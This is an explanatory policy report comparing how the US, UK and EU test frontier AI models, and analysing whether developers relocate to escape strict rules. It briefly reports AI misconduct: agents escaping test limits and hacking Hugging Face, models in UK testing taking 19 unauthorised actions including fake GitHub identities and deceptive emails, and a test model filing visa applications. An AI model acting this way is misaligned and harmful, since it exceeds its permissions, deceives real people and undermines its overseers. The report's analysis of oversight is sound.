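# Jurisdiction shopping by AI developers and joint international safety evaluation

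## Who regulates and tests advanced AI in the US, the UK and the EU

Jurisdiction shopping in AI means choosing where to incorporate, or where to train, test or release a model, because the rules there are less demanding. Governments worry about it because a company that can leave, or plausibly threaten to, has some leverage over any rule it finds burdensome. Joint safety evaluation, in which institutes from several governments test models together, is one proposal for reducing that leverage. How much a company could gain by moving depends on how the rules differ, and in 2026 they differed a good deal and changed often.

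The rules at issue concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies build them, and most are headquartered in the United States or China. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that this puts them "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach".

### One model, from training to release

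A company in San Francisco might train its next model in a Texan data centre and plan to sell it in New York, London and Paris. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and takes months and a great many specialised chips.

No US federal law requires the company to ask permission first, but California (S.B. 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (S.B. 315) have each enacted versions of four duties: write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess the model's dangerous capabilities, and reduce the risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS of nine sets of rules as of June 2026, finds these duties in all nine. The California and New York laws put duties only on developers, so the location of the chips makes little difference under those laws. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024,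 would also have covered suppliers of computing power. The UK has no statute on frontier models. Because the company plans to sell in Paris, the EU AI Act applies to it wherever the training happens.

Staff at AI companies usually use a new model internally, for coding or research, before its release, and problems can arise even at this stage. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ministers to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after this incident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

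Few laws cover developers' internal use of their own AI models. Computer-crime law covers a break-in, and California requires its largest developers to send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. All three state laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but legal researchers at LawAI thought it "far from clear" that the Hugging Face breach triggered any duty to disclose.

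An AI company tests its own models and may also have an outside firm or a government test them. According to CSIS, Illinois requires outside evaluation, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used it. Testing by the US federal government or the British government is voluntary.

Developers release a model either as a closed model, which customers use through the company's servers, or as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and nobody can recall. After either kind of release, the developer's home country and each country where the product is on sale can apply their own laws. A developer that needs no licence to release a model can therefore still lose the right to supply it. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive that barred people without US citizenship from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable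 5. The directive "effectively took" both off the market until the company had strengthened their security (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

### What evaluators do, and what they need to see

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. In a cybersecurity evaluation, for instance, testers might record how far a model gets into a mock computer network without help. Scores are most informative when compared. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, roughly matched the cyber skills of closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

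How much a test can reveal depends on the evaluator's access. An evaluator who can only send prompts, as a customer does, cannot tell whether a model that refuses to help with an attack lacks the skill or is only blocked by its safeguards. If the model has the skill, someone who later gets round the safeguards can use it. Evaluators therefore ask for versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. American developers "frequently" supply them, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency.

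This kind of testing is itself risky. In July 2026 the British institute gave models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included using fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours but could not fully explain why the models turned from the test environment to real targets.

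Testing a model, even one without safeguards, does not reveal how the company trained it, the results of the company's own tests, or which incidents staff have already seen. Evaluators also need internal documents and people who will answer questions about them. The British government has begun to take an interest in this. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promises support for "AI verification", meaning methods for checking claims about how a company developed and tested a system.

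Open-weight models avoid most of these difficulties. A government can download and test one without asking permission, but only after it has been released to the public.

### The UK: a research body that relies on goodwill

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. It is a research organisation inside government with more than 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but that it has no legal power to make companies share those models and depends on their goodwill.

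The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in November 2026 that UK AISI is not a regulator. It said voluntary co-operation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that any action will follow when it and the company disagree about safety. The last problem is probably the most serious, because a company could release a model the day after UK AISI concluded that it was dangerous. The committee listed ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of any power to halt a deployment, weak controls on internal use, and no independent check on companies' safety claims.

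Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged "binding regulation" for the few companies that build the most powerful models, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. Ministers later said they would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. But the 2026 King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, contained no AI bill.

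On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that companies develop frontier AI mainly in the US and China, and that Britain could lose access to it by regulating alone. The fear of losing access can discourage regulation even if no developer relocates. Other ministers have sounded more willing to act. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", and officials are looking at how to collect reports of serious AI incidents and near misses.

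In the meantime, the institute exerts its influence through advice. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read out part of a letter from UK AISI at a parliamentary hearing (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute warned him that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development.

### The US: voluntary agreements and three names

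The American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute, under a 2023 executive order. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The newest name seems to follow from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), a 29 September order in which the president replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch.

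CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, chiefly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses rival countries' systems, including for hidden backdoors, and represents the US abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. There is some tension between this last task and joint testing with the governments that write such regulation.

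The agreements started in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the centre had renegotiated the two older deals to fit the administration's priorities. The agreements allow tests before and after release, some in classified settings. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It has published assessments of Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

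### The US testing scheme of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House briefly considered requiring some proof of safety before release, but chose a voluntary scheme in its executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

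The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to design a framework that developers could join. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners", organisations that get early access to strengthen their defences. Under a closing clause, nothing in the scheme authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance. Security agencies and the Treasury hold the main authority over the scheme. NIST is only consulted, so CAISI makes no decisions of its own in it.

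Officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August but declined to publish it. The only available details come from people close to the talks. They say it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, although one of Nolan's sources said that nobody had clearly defined either phrase. Companies should submit versions that are close to launch. The government would hold them in high-security environments and log all access, and the developer's employees would have limited use of the model during the review. If that is right, the framework would affect internal use, which most rules do not cover.

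Open-weight models appear to fall outside the voluntary US review, including the Chinese releases that most worry US officials. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank, made the opposite criticism, calling the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Both have a point. A company may decline the review, so it has little reason to leave the country to avoid it, but after the June export controls it might hesitate to decline.

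In late September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord on safety controls for frontier models (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Executive Order, Industry Accord*). On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to co-ordinate federal policy, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology.

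*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders told companies that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated". The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, one of the Force's vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so the demand rests on political pressure. Legal duties to report come from the states. New York gives companies 72 hours to report, and in California the deadline depends on how serious the incident is.

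### The EU: an office with a statute

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has powers that the other two bodies lack. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine developers that refuse. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies can still release a model in Europe without the office's approval. The Act also does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, and CSIS describes the question of whether to require this as controversial in Europe too. A Code of Practice details how companies can meet their safety and security duties.

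| | UK AISI | CAISSI (US) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Research body inside government, with no statute of its own | Direction from the commerce secretary; voluntary agreements | EU AI Act |
| Power to compel access | None | None | Yes, to documents and to models |
| Power to block release | None | None, though the US government has used export controls | No approval before release; can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
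| Publication | Selected evaluations and research | Some assessments, including of Chinese models | Must publish a list of models that pose systemic risk; no general duty to publish test results |

All three take part in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members, which also include similar bodies from France and Japan, compare methods and run joint tests.

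## What counts as jurisdiction shopping

A company with offices in San Francisco, a data centre in Texas and customers in Paris probably chose those places for reasons that have little to do with avoiding rules. Such a choice counts as jurisdiction shopping only if three conditions hold. The company must have been able to afford to do the same thing in at least two places. The rules must differ between those places, either on paper or in how strictly officials enforce them. And the company must have chosen its location at least partly because the rules there are less demanding.

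In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala gives the old example of merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast, in another jurisdiction. The merchants could reach either harbour, only one had the tax, and they made the detour because of it. Marwala worries that AI developers "might move development" in the same way, but names no developer that has done so.

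Regulatory arbitrage is a broader term for any gain from exploiting a difference between two sets of rules, and a company can often do it without relocating. Chrysler designed a small car in 2001 so that US environmental rules would treat it as a light truck. It imported the cars as passenger vehicles, which were taxed less, and then removed the rear seats. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives this example in its study of "avoision", conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. The paper applies the word to behaviour that obeys the letter of a law, runs against its purpose and makes economic sense. Jurisdiction shopping is also usually legal and profitable, but it need not defeat the purpose of any law. For example, if a country regulates data centres to protect its own water supply, a company that builds abroad instead does not draw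 on that supply.

Companies usually have several reasons for a large investment, so a difference in rules may not have been decisive. One test is whether the company would still have gone where it did if both places had had the same rules. The answer matters to governments considering common rules, because these would change the plans only of companies for which the difference was decisive.

### What a company can move

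A company can relocate one activity and leave the rest where it is. What it escapes depends on which activity it moves.

| What moves | What the company may escape | What usually still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Company law, some taxes | Safety duties tied to developing or selling a model |
| Staff | Employment law, duties on work done in the country | Rules on the products the staff build |
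| Training runs | Copyright law on copying for training, duties on local data centres | Duties on the developer, rules on sale |
| Other computing work, such as running a finished model | Duties on local cloud providers, some data rules | Laws that protect people where they live |
| First release | Delay and paperwork before launch | The strict country's rules, once the product is on sale there |
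| Choice of evaluator | A more demanding examiner | The legal standard, if there is one |

The legal seat is the easiest to move. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* lists Tesla and SpaceX among companies that have left Delaware for Texas, and Dropbox among those that chose Nevada. An AI company could do the same without moving its engineers or chips, but its duties under most safety laws would stay much the same.

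Moving a training run has a larger effect on copyright, because the law that governs an act of copying is normally the law of the country where the copying happens. The EU has tried to remove the advantage of training elsewhere with a market-access rule, which applies to anyone who sells in a territory, wherever they are based. According to *Copyright and AI*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, any general-purpose model on the EU market must comply with EU copyright law. But Yew and colleagues consider it an open question whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU.

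Companies have also tried to use the location of their servers as a defence. Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply because the processing took place on remote machines. The court refused to dismiss the case, since Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois. Rules on the data centres themselves are easier to escape. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers keep records of very large computing jobs and check who their customers are. It warns that AI work would move to places with less oversight unless many countries adopted the scheme.

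A company can launch a closed model in a permissive country and release it in a stricter one months later. The place of first release hardly matters for an open-weight model, since people everywhere get it at once. A developer may not need to move to choose its evaluator. Where testing is voluntary, or where the law requires an outside test without naming the tester, the developer can go to the evaluator it expects to be most lenient.

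### Behaviour that looks similar

Suppose a developer trains its next model in a Gulf state because electricity there costs half as much as at home. After arriving, it discovers that no official asks how it tests models internally. This is not jurisdiction shopping, because the developer did not move for the weaker oversight. The risk to the public may be the same either way, but the remedy differs. If the Gulf state adopted strict rules, this developer would probably stay for the electricity and comply, while one that had come for the weak rules might leave. A developer's motive can also change over time. If power becomes just as cheap at home and the developer renews its lease because it has grown used to the lack of questions, the renewal is jurisdiction shopping.

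A start-up in Manchester that rents chips in Texas because no British supplier has enough fails the test for another reason: it has no real choice of place, even if it likes Texan law. A company that opens a laboratory in a strict country because customers trust products from there is choosing among rules, but it is choosing stricter ones. By contrast, a company that moves its testing team from a country where it must report dangerous results to one where it need not is jurisdiction shopping, even if its headquarters, chips and customers stay where they were.

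Political pressure is harder to classify. If a company leaves because ministers threatened its contracts over a quarrel with its founder, it is escaping the way officials treat it. A rival on better terms with the government would have no reason to leave. But if the ministers are enforcing a safety rule that binds every developer, a company that leaves is still jurisdiction shopping, even if it complains of persecution.

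Companies sometimes respond to strict rules without moving any activity. A company that keeps a product out of a strict market gives up its sales there, but it would have sold the product in other countries anyway, so no activity has moved. A company that threatens to leave is trying to change the rules where it already is.

### OpenAI's submission on copyright

In December 2024 the British government consulted on whether AI developers should need permission to train on copyrighted work. It favoured an exception that would allow training unless the right holder had opted out. OpenAI wanted a broader exception with no opt-out. In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), the company wrote that developers decide where to train "based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance", and that complex and expensive requirements would give them incentives to train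 elsewhere. OpenAI had recently announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres. It said that exceptions in US copyright law such as fair use, which permits some copying without a licence, made investing in the United States possible.

On its face, this meets all three conditions. Developers can choose where to build, copyright law differs between countries, and OpenAI named the law as a reason. But the company was lobbying to change that law, so it had a motive to exaggerate the law's importance. OpenAI's cover note, *Our response to the UK’s copyright consultation* (2025), told Britain to adopt policies that promote innovation or "cede AI leadership". Two of the three factors on OpenAI's list are also ambiguous, because infrastructure cost depends partly on land and power, and clear rules can still be strict.

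OpenAI's answers to other questions are consistent with a company that values being able to choose where it trains. It opposed applying British copyright law to models trained abroad, which would have removed much of the gain from training elsewhere. Its stated reason was that such a rule would infringe other countries' sovereignty. It also predicted that developers would "deprioritize the market" if Britain required them to disclose more sensitive information than other countries did. That warning was about withholding products, which is separate from choosing where to train.

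A year later, the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of the economic effects of reform, said officials knew of no frontier model training in UK data centres. *Permission to Learn*, a report by the think tank Onward, blames copyright law and notes that even Stability AI, a London company, says it trains entirely outside the UK. But Onward also complains of restrictive planning rules for data centres and the highest industrial electricity costs in the developed world. Either could keep training out of Britain even if copyright law were ideal.

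The UK Government's accompanying *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expected permissive copyright law, alongside other factors, to attract model development, but called the evidence on copyright's effects in the UK "limited and uncertain". The government also dropped its preference for the opt-out scheme. Copyright probably has some influence on where companies train, but nobody has shown that it is decisive. A company avoiding Britain because of electricity prices would also have had good reason to send the same submission.

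*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) treats OpenAI's submission as an example of a common industry argument that strict rules drive away talent and capital. Abiri answers it with the work of the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, punitive bankruptcy law, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. Several of these are also rules, so a founder who leaves France for a country with gentler bankruptcy law is jurisdiction shopping, though for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

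Jurisdiction shopping is also unusually easy to find in copyright, because which law applies depends largely on where a model is trained, whereas the American state safety laws apply to a developer wherever it trains its models.

### Choosing a sandbox in Europe

Countries can apply the same rules differently. The EU AI Act requires every member state to provide a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test a new AI system under official supervision before putting it on the market. Sandboxes mainly serve "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and have little to do with frontier models. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, predicts that companies will engage in "sandbox arbitrage" by choosing the country where they expect the most lenient treatment. A regulator might be lenient because it knows less than the companies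 do, or because it wants to attract them.

Companies appear to gain fairly little from a sandbox, judging by Ahern's own account. A sandbox cannot suspend the law for its participants. A company that follows its agreed plan in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act, but third parties can still sue it for harm. At the end, the company receives a report on the tests but no certificate of compliance. Large companies may prefer to skip the sandbox, rely on their lawyers and go straight to the formal assessment.

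Under the Act, the Commission is supposed to ensure that taking part in any national sandbox has the same legal effect throughout the EU. This is sensible for companies, which would otherwise have to repeat the exercise in each country, but it also makes the most lenient sandbox more valuable, because a report from there counts everywhere. Recognising all sandboxes equally without holding them to a common standard could therefore encourage the behaviour that worries Ahern, who wants the Commission to co-ordinate the schemes closely.

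So far this is a forecast. Spain started its sandbox early, accepting 12 of the 44 applications to its first round, and testing began in April 2025. The numbers show some demand for sandboxes, but not whether any applicant had compared Spain with another country.

### Ireland and the privacy regulator

Critics of jurisdiction shopping often cite Ireland. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law in force since 2018, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the regulator in the country of its main European establishment. For Google and Meta, that country is Ireland. Privacy campaigners have long accused the Irish regulator of being slow and lenient, and some claim regulatory capture, meaning that it came to serve the technology companies it was supposed to oversee.

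The accusation combines two claims that need separate evidence, one about jurisdiction shopping (why the companies came) and one about capture (how the regulator behaved once they were there). A company might come for low taxes and later win over the regulator, or it might come because the regulator was already lenient. Google and Facebook (now Meta) chose Dublin in the 2000s, years before the GDPR, and Ireland offered them a low corporate tax rate and an English-speaking workforce. Privacy enforcement is therefore unlikely to have been their main reason for coming, though it could be a reason to stay.

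The regulator's record is also inconclusive. In May 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion, then the largest penalty under the GDPR, which is hard to reconcile with outright capture. But it imposed the fine only after the other European regulators had overruled it and required one, so the complaint that it was lenient had some basis. The case is stronger evidence that one country's enforcement can matter to a whole continent than that any company moved to exploit it.

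*Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a comparison of the terms of six AI services, found that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft named Ireland as the jurisdiction in their European terms. Consumers' local laws still applied under those terms, so choosing Ireland gave the companies little escape from consumer protection. Under DeepSeek's terms, only Chinese law applied, wherever the customer lived.

### What would prove the motive

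Companies gain by blaming regulation when they lobby, but they would rather talk about jobs and cheap energy when they announce a new site, so their stated motives may be misleading. There are also few frontier developers, and because their data centres take years to plan, a company may avoid a country over a law that it expects but that has not yet passed. Yew and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was little documentation of avoision under the EU AI Act, partly because the law was so new.

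Research on other industries suggests what better evidence would look like. American companies in bankruptcy could sometimes choose where to file, and Delaware became a favourite in the early 1990s. *Bankruptcy Shocks and Legal Labor Markets* (2022) cites earlier research as evidence that companies did not go there for expert lawyers, since Delaware was then a "sleepy, backwater bankruptcy district" with hardly any bankruptcy professionals. When a place has few other advantages, its rules or judges are the most likely attraction. The equivalent for AI would be a developer that accepted more expensive electricity and a worse supply of engineers to train under weaker rules.

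Timing can also help show whether regulation caused a move. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines sales of new digital tokens, which companies could run from almost anywhere to raise money. In July 2017 US regulators signalled tougher enforcement, while no comparable change happened across Europe. A sudden shift of sales towards Europe at that point would therefore suggest that American enforcement was the cause, though researchers would still need to rule out others. They could apply the same design to an AI safety law that binds only the largest developers. If companies just above the threshold moved work abroad and similar companies just below it stayed, that would suggest the law caused the move.

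The most direct evidence would be a company's own planning documents. A memo that compared two sites and estimated what each country's safety rules would cost the company would be better evidence than consultation responses, especially if the company wrote it before it had anything to lobby for.

### When choosing among rules is useful

Some choice among rules is healthy. Governments do not know in advance which rules for a new technology will work, and they can learn from one another only if they try different things. The sandbox spread this way. Britain's financial regulator opened the first one for financial technology in 2016, and by 2024, by Ahern's count, about 70 per cent of EU member states had something similar. Researchers have linked sandboxes to higher investment, although Ahern notes that studies of their effectiveness remain scarce. In March 2026 the British government put off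 copyright legislation and proposed to watch how transparency rules worked in the EU and parts of the United States.

Governments can also learn from departures. If a rule makes careful and careless companies leave alike, it may be badly designed. Similar arguments apply among international organisations. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) discusses forum shopping, in which governments and others choose the international body most likely to favour them, and concludes that it "may help or hinder AI governance". Powerful states have used it most successfully, but weaker ones can also use it to challenge arrangements they dislike.

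These benefits depend largely on who is harmed when a rule turns out to be too weak. If a country allows risky delivery robots on its own pavements, its own residents take most of the risk and can vote to end the trial. Copyright already fits this pattern less well, since British writers have no vote on the American law under which developers copy their books. Dangerous frontier models fit it far worse. People in every country could suffer from a cyberattack that such a model made possible, and if the developer had released the weights, the government that allowed the release could not reverse it.

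## Why developers might seek weak rules and governments might offer them

A government that worries about dangerous models has reason to want strict rules, but it may settle for weak ones if it expects strict rules to drive its AI companies abroad. In a race to the bottom, governments weaken their rules in turn to attract or keep companies that can move, and each ends up with weaker rules than it would have chosen if the others had not weakened theirs.

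*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, gave an early version of this argument. It said that private AI companies "can generally relocate easily", so regulating them nationally might lead to competition between governments instead of more careful development. The paper gives this point only one sentence, with a footnote citing research that found such competition, along with international co-operation, can also raise standards. Most of the paper concerns a different race, in which companies cut their own safety work to release sooner. The two races are connected because a company in a hurry to release has more to gain from a country whose rules wouldn't delay it.

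Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Strict safety rules cost developers money and time.
2. Developers can avoid the rules by moving.
3. Developers save more by moving than the move costs them.
4. Governments value the industry enough to weaken their rules in order to attract or keep it.
5. Harm from a dangerous model crosses borders, so the country with the weakest rules sets the risk for everyone.

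If all five are true, a country that keeps strict rules alone loses its industry without becoming much safer. The race toward weaker rules can start before any company leaves, because ministers may relax theirs in advance. Nobody then finds out whether the companies would have left.

### What strict rules cost, and what a move would save

Testing a model takes staff and computing power, but delaying its release may hurt the developer more. As Askell and colleagues explain, the first company to release a new kind of system can lock in customers and secure scarce hardware and talent before its rivals do. They concede that this advantage may be small or absent, since a later company can copy the leader's research and has a better idea of what regulators will accept.

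Frontier developers also already do much of what current laws require. CSIS found that the most demanding American state bills had failed to gain traction, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. A company that has already written a safety framework loses little when a state makes it publish one. This is a good reason to doubt that today's state laws would drive developers abroad, but stricter laws might. A law that held back every release until an outside evaluator approved it would be a far greater burden.

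Developers may also be unable to relocate. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the US executive branch could use existing export controls to block a departure, and probably would. But if a rule applies only to models trained in a country, a developer can escape it by moving just its training runs abroad.

A company that is free to move will do so only if it is worthwhile. Suppose a country requires strict testing of every frontier model, which costs a developer $300 million per model in fees and delay. If the developer releases three models a year, the rule costs it $900 million a year. Moving to a country with no such rule costs $5 billion, which the developer would recover in about 5.6 years. These figures and the variations in the table are invented.

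| Invented scenario | Yearly saving | Cost of moving | Years to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company moves to a country with no testing rule, and the old rule covers only companies based in the strict country | $900m | $5bn | 5.6 |
| The same move, but the new country has its own tests, costing $200m per model | $300m | $5bn | 16.7 |
| The rule covers only models trained in the strict country, and the company moves only its training | $900m | $1bn | 1.1 |
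| The company moves, but the rule covers every model on sale in the strict country | None | $5bn | Never, if it keeps selling there |

Even 5.6 years is optimistic. If the company discounts future savings by 10 per cent a year, it needs about eight and a half years to break even. The new country might also adopt a testing law. If it did so after three years, the company would have recovered only $2.7 billion of the $5 billion it had spent. On these figures, moving the whole company makes sense only if the difference in rules is large and lasting, and the new country can remove most of the gain without matching the first country's rules exactly. Moving a single activity is much easier to justify, if the rule depends on where that activity takes place.

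### Two governments choosing their rules

Some governments do offer weak rules to attract the industry. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wrote in the *Financial Times* that his country would give AI companies the most attractive legal and tax framework in the world, according to ABC Color's *Milei ofrece desregulación y baja fiscalidad para el sector de la IA* (2026). By November he was presenting Argentina as a home for data centres, as ABC News' *Argentina’s Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026) describes. His timing had much to do with opposition to data centres from residents and policymakers in the United States and Europe. Escaping local opposition to a data centre is different from escaping a safety test, so Milei's offer is only weak evidence that governments compete over safety rules.

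A race also requires stricter governments to respond. The British business secretary came closer to this when he rejected compulsory testing, partly because Britain might lose access to frontier models. However, he was worried that companies would withhold products rather than move away.

A simple game shows why a government might respond even if it wants everyone to be strict. Two countries, A and B, each choose strict or lax rules. Each payoff combines the value of the AI industry with the safety of the country's residents, and higher is better. The numbers are again invented, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

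| Companies can move | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 3 by being strict and 4 by being lax, because lax rules attract B's companies. If B is lax, A gets 1 by being strict and 2 by being lax. A does better with lax rules either way, and so does B. They both choose lax rules and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

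If companies cannot move, a lax country no longer gains any from a strict one, but both face some extra risk from the developers in the lax country. Each therefore gets 2.5 when their rules differ.

| Companies cannot move | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **A is lax** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

If B is strict, A now gets 3 with strict rules and 2.5 with lax ones. If B is lax, A gets 2.5 with strict rules and 2 with lax ones. A therefore does better with strict rules in both cases, even though neither government cares more about safety than before.

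Real industries fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *m* be the share of the industry that would move, from 0 to 1, and suppose that when the rules differ, the lax country gets 2.5 + 1.5*m* and the strict one gets 2.5 − 1.5*m*. Lax rules are then the better choice for a government only if *m* is more than one third. The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers, but more generally, governments may be able to stop the race without stopping every company from moving.

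Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies co-operate, and four of them correspond to payoffs in the first table. Co-operation is easier when both companies gain a lot from restraint (the 3s), both lose a lot without it (the 2s), a company that abandons restraint alone gains little (the 4), and a company that keeps to it alone loses little (the 1). The fifth condition is trust. Keeping companies from relocating helps by lowering the 4 and raising the 1.

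Governments can also revise their choices, which the single-round case ignores. Suppose that once either country adopts lax rules, the other responds by adopting them permanently. The country that moves first gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. A country will therefore stay strict if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. A minister facing an election may not be that patient, and a legislature may take years to respond to a rival's change of rules.

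In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took their opponent's previous move into account and chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. This is a little worrying because most governments that want an AI industry are well behind the United States and China. But the participants were individuals in a simplified race, whereas governments have to deal with courts, voters and a civil service.

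### Do governments really race?

Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour rules, environmental protection, corporate governance and banking. They pointed out that a regulatory race occurs only if companies move in response to differences in regulation and governments set their rules to influence those moves. They found that both conditions hold "only in rare circumstances". More commonly, domestic politics leads different places to adopt different rules. When rules converge, it is usually because governments have deliberately harmonised them or copied one another.

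*The Race to the Middle*, a law-review article, argues that American states tend towards mainstream regulation. Companies like familiar rules, and rules are more useful to everyone when they fit with those of other states. A state that stays in the mainstream is also less likely to provoke federal intervention. Recent state laws on frontier AI seem to fit this pattern, since they share the same basic duties. But they would look much the same if lobbying had weakened every state's rules to match what the industry was already doing.

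The comparison with American states is weaker for countries, because no federal government can step in if they all choose lax rules. Legal scholar Peter Swire accepts that critics made cogent points against earlier versions of the race-to-the-bottom argument, but he argues that competition among the states would still cause significant failures if the federal government repealed its minimum environmental standards. Most countries are already in that position on frontier AI, with no binding minimum above them. The EU's member states are an exception.

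The historical record makes a general race to weaken rules unlikely, but it does not rule one out in a small industry that many governments consider strategically important. A government might care more about losing one frontier developer than about losing a hundred ordinary factories.

### When the weakest rules set the risk

Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, argue that purely national rules are poorly suited to AI because its effects cross borders. Lawmakers have little ability, and often little willingness, to control how their decisions affect people in other countries. They conclude that co-ordination has to cover all the countries affected.

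The risk from weak AI rules depends on how weak they are where capable developers work. A country with no AI rules and no AI developers adds very little danger, so the laxest country does not necessarily set the risk for everyone. Relocation is a problem because the arrival of one developer could make that country's lack of rules dangerous.

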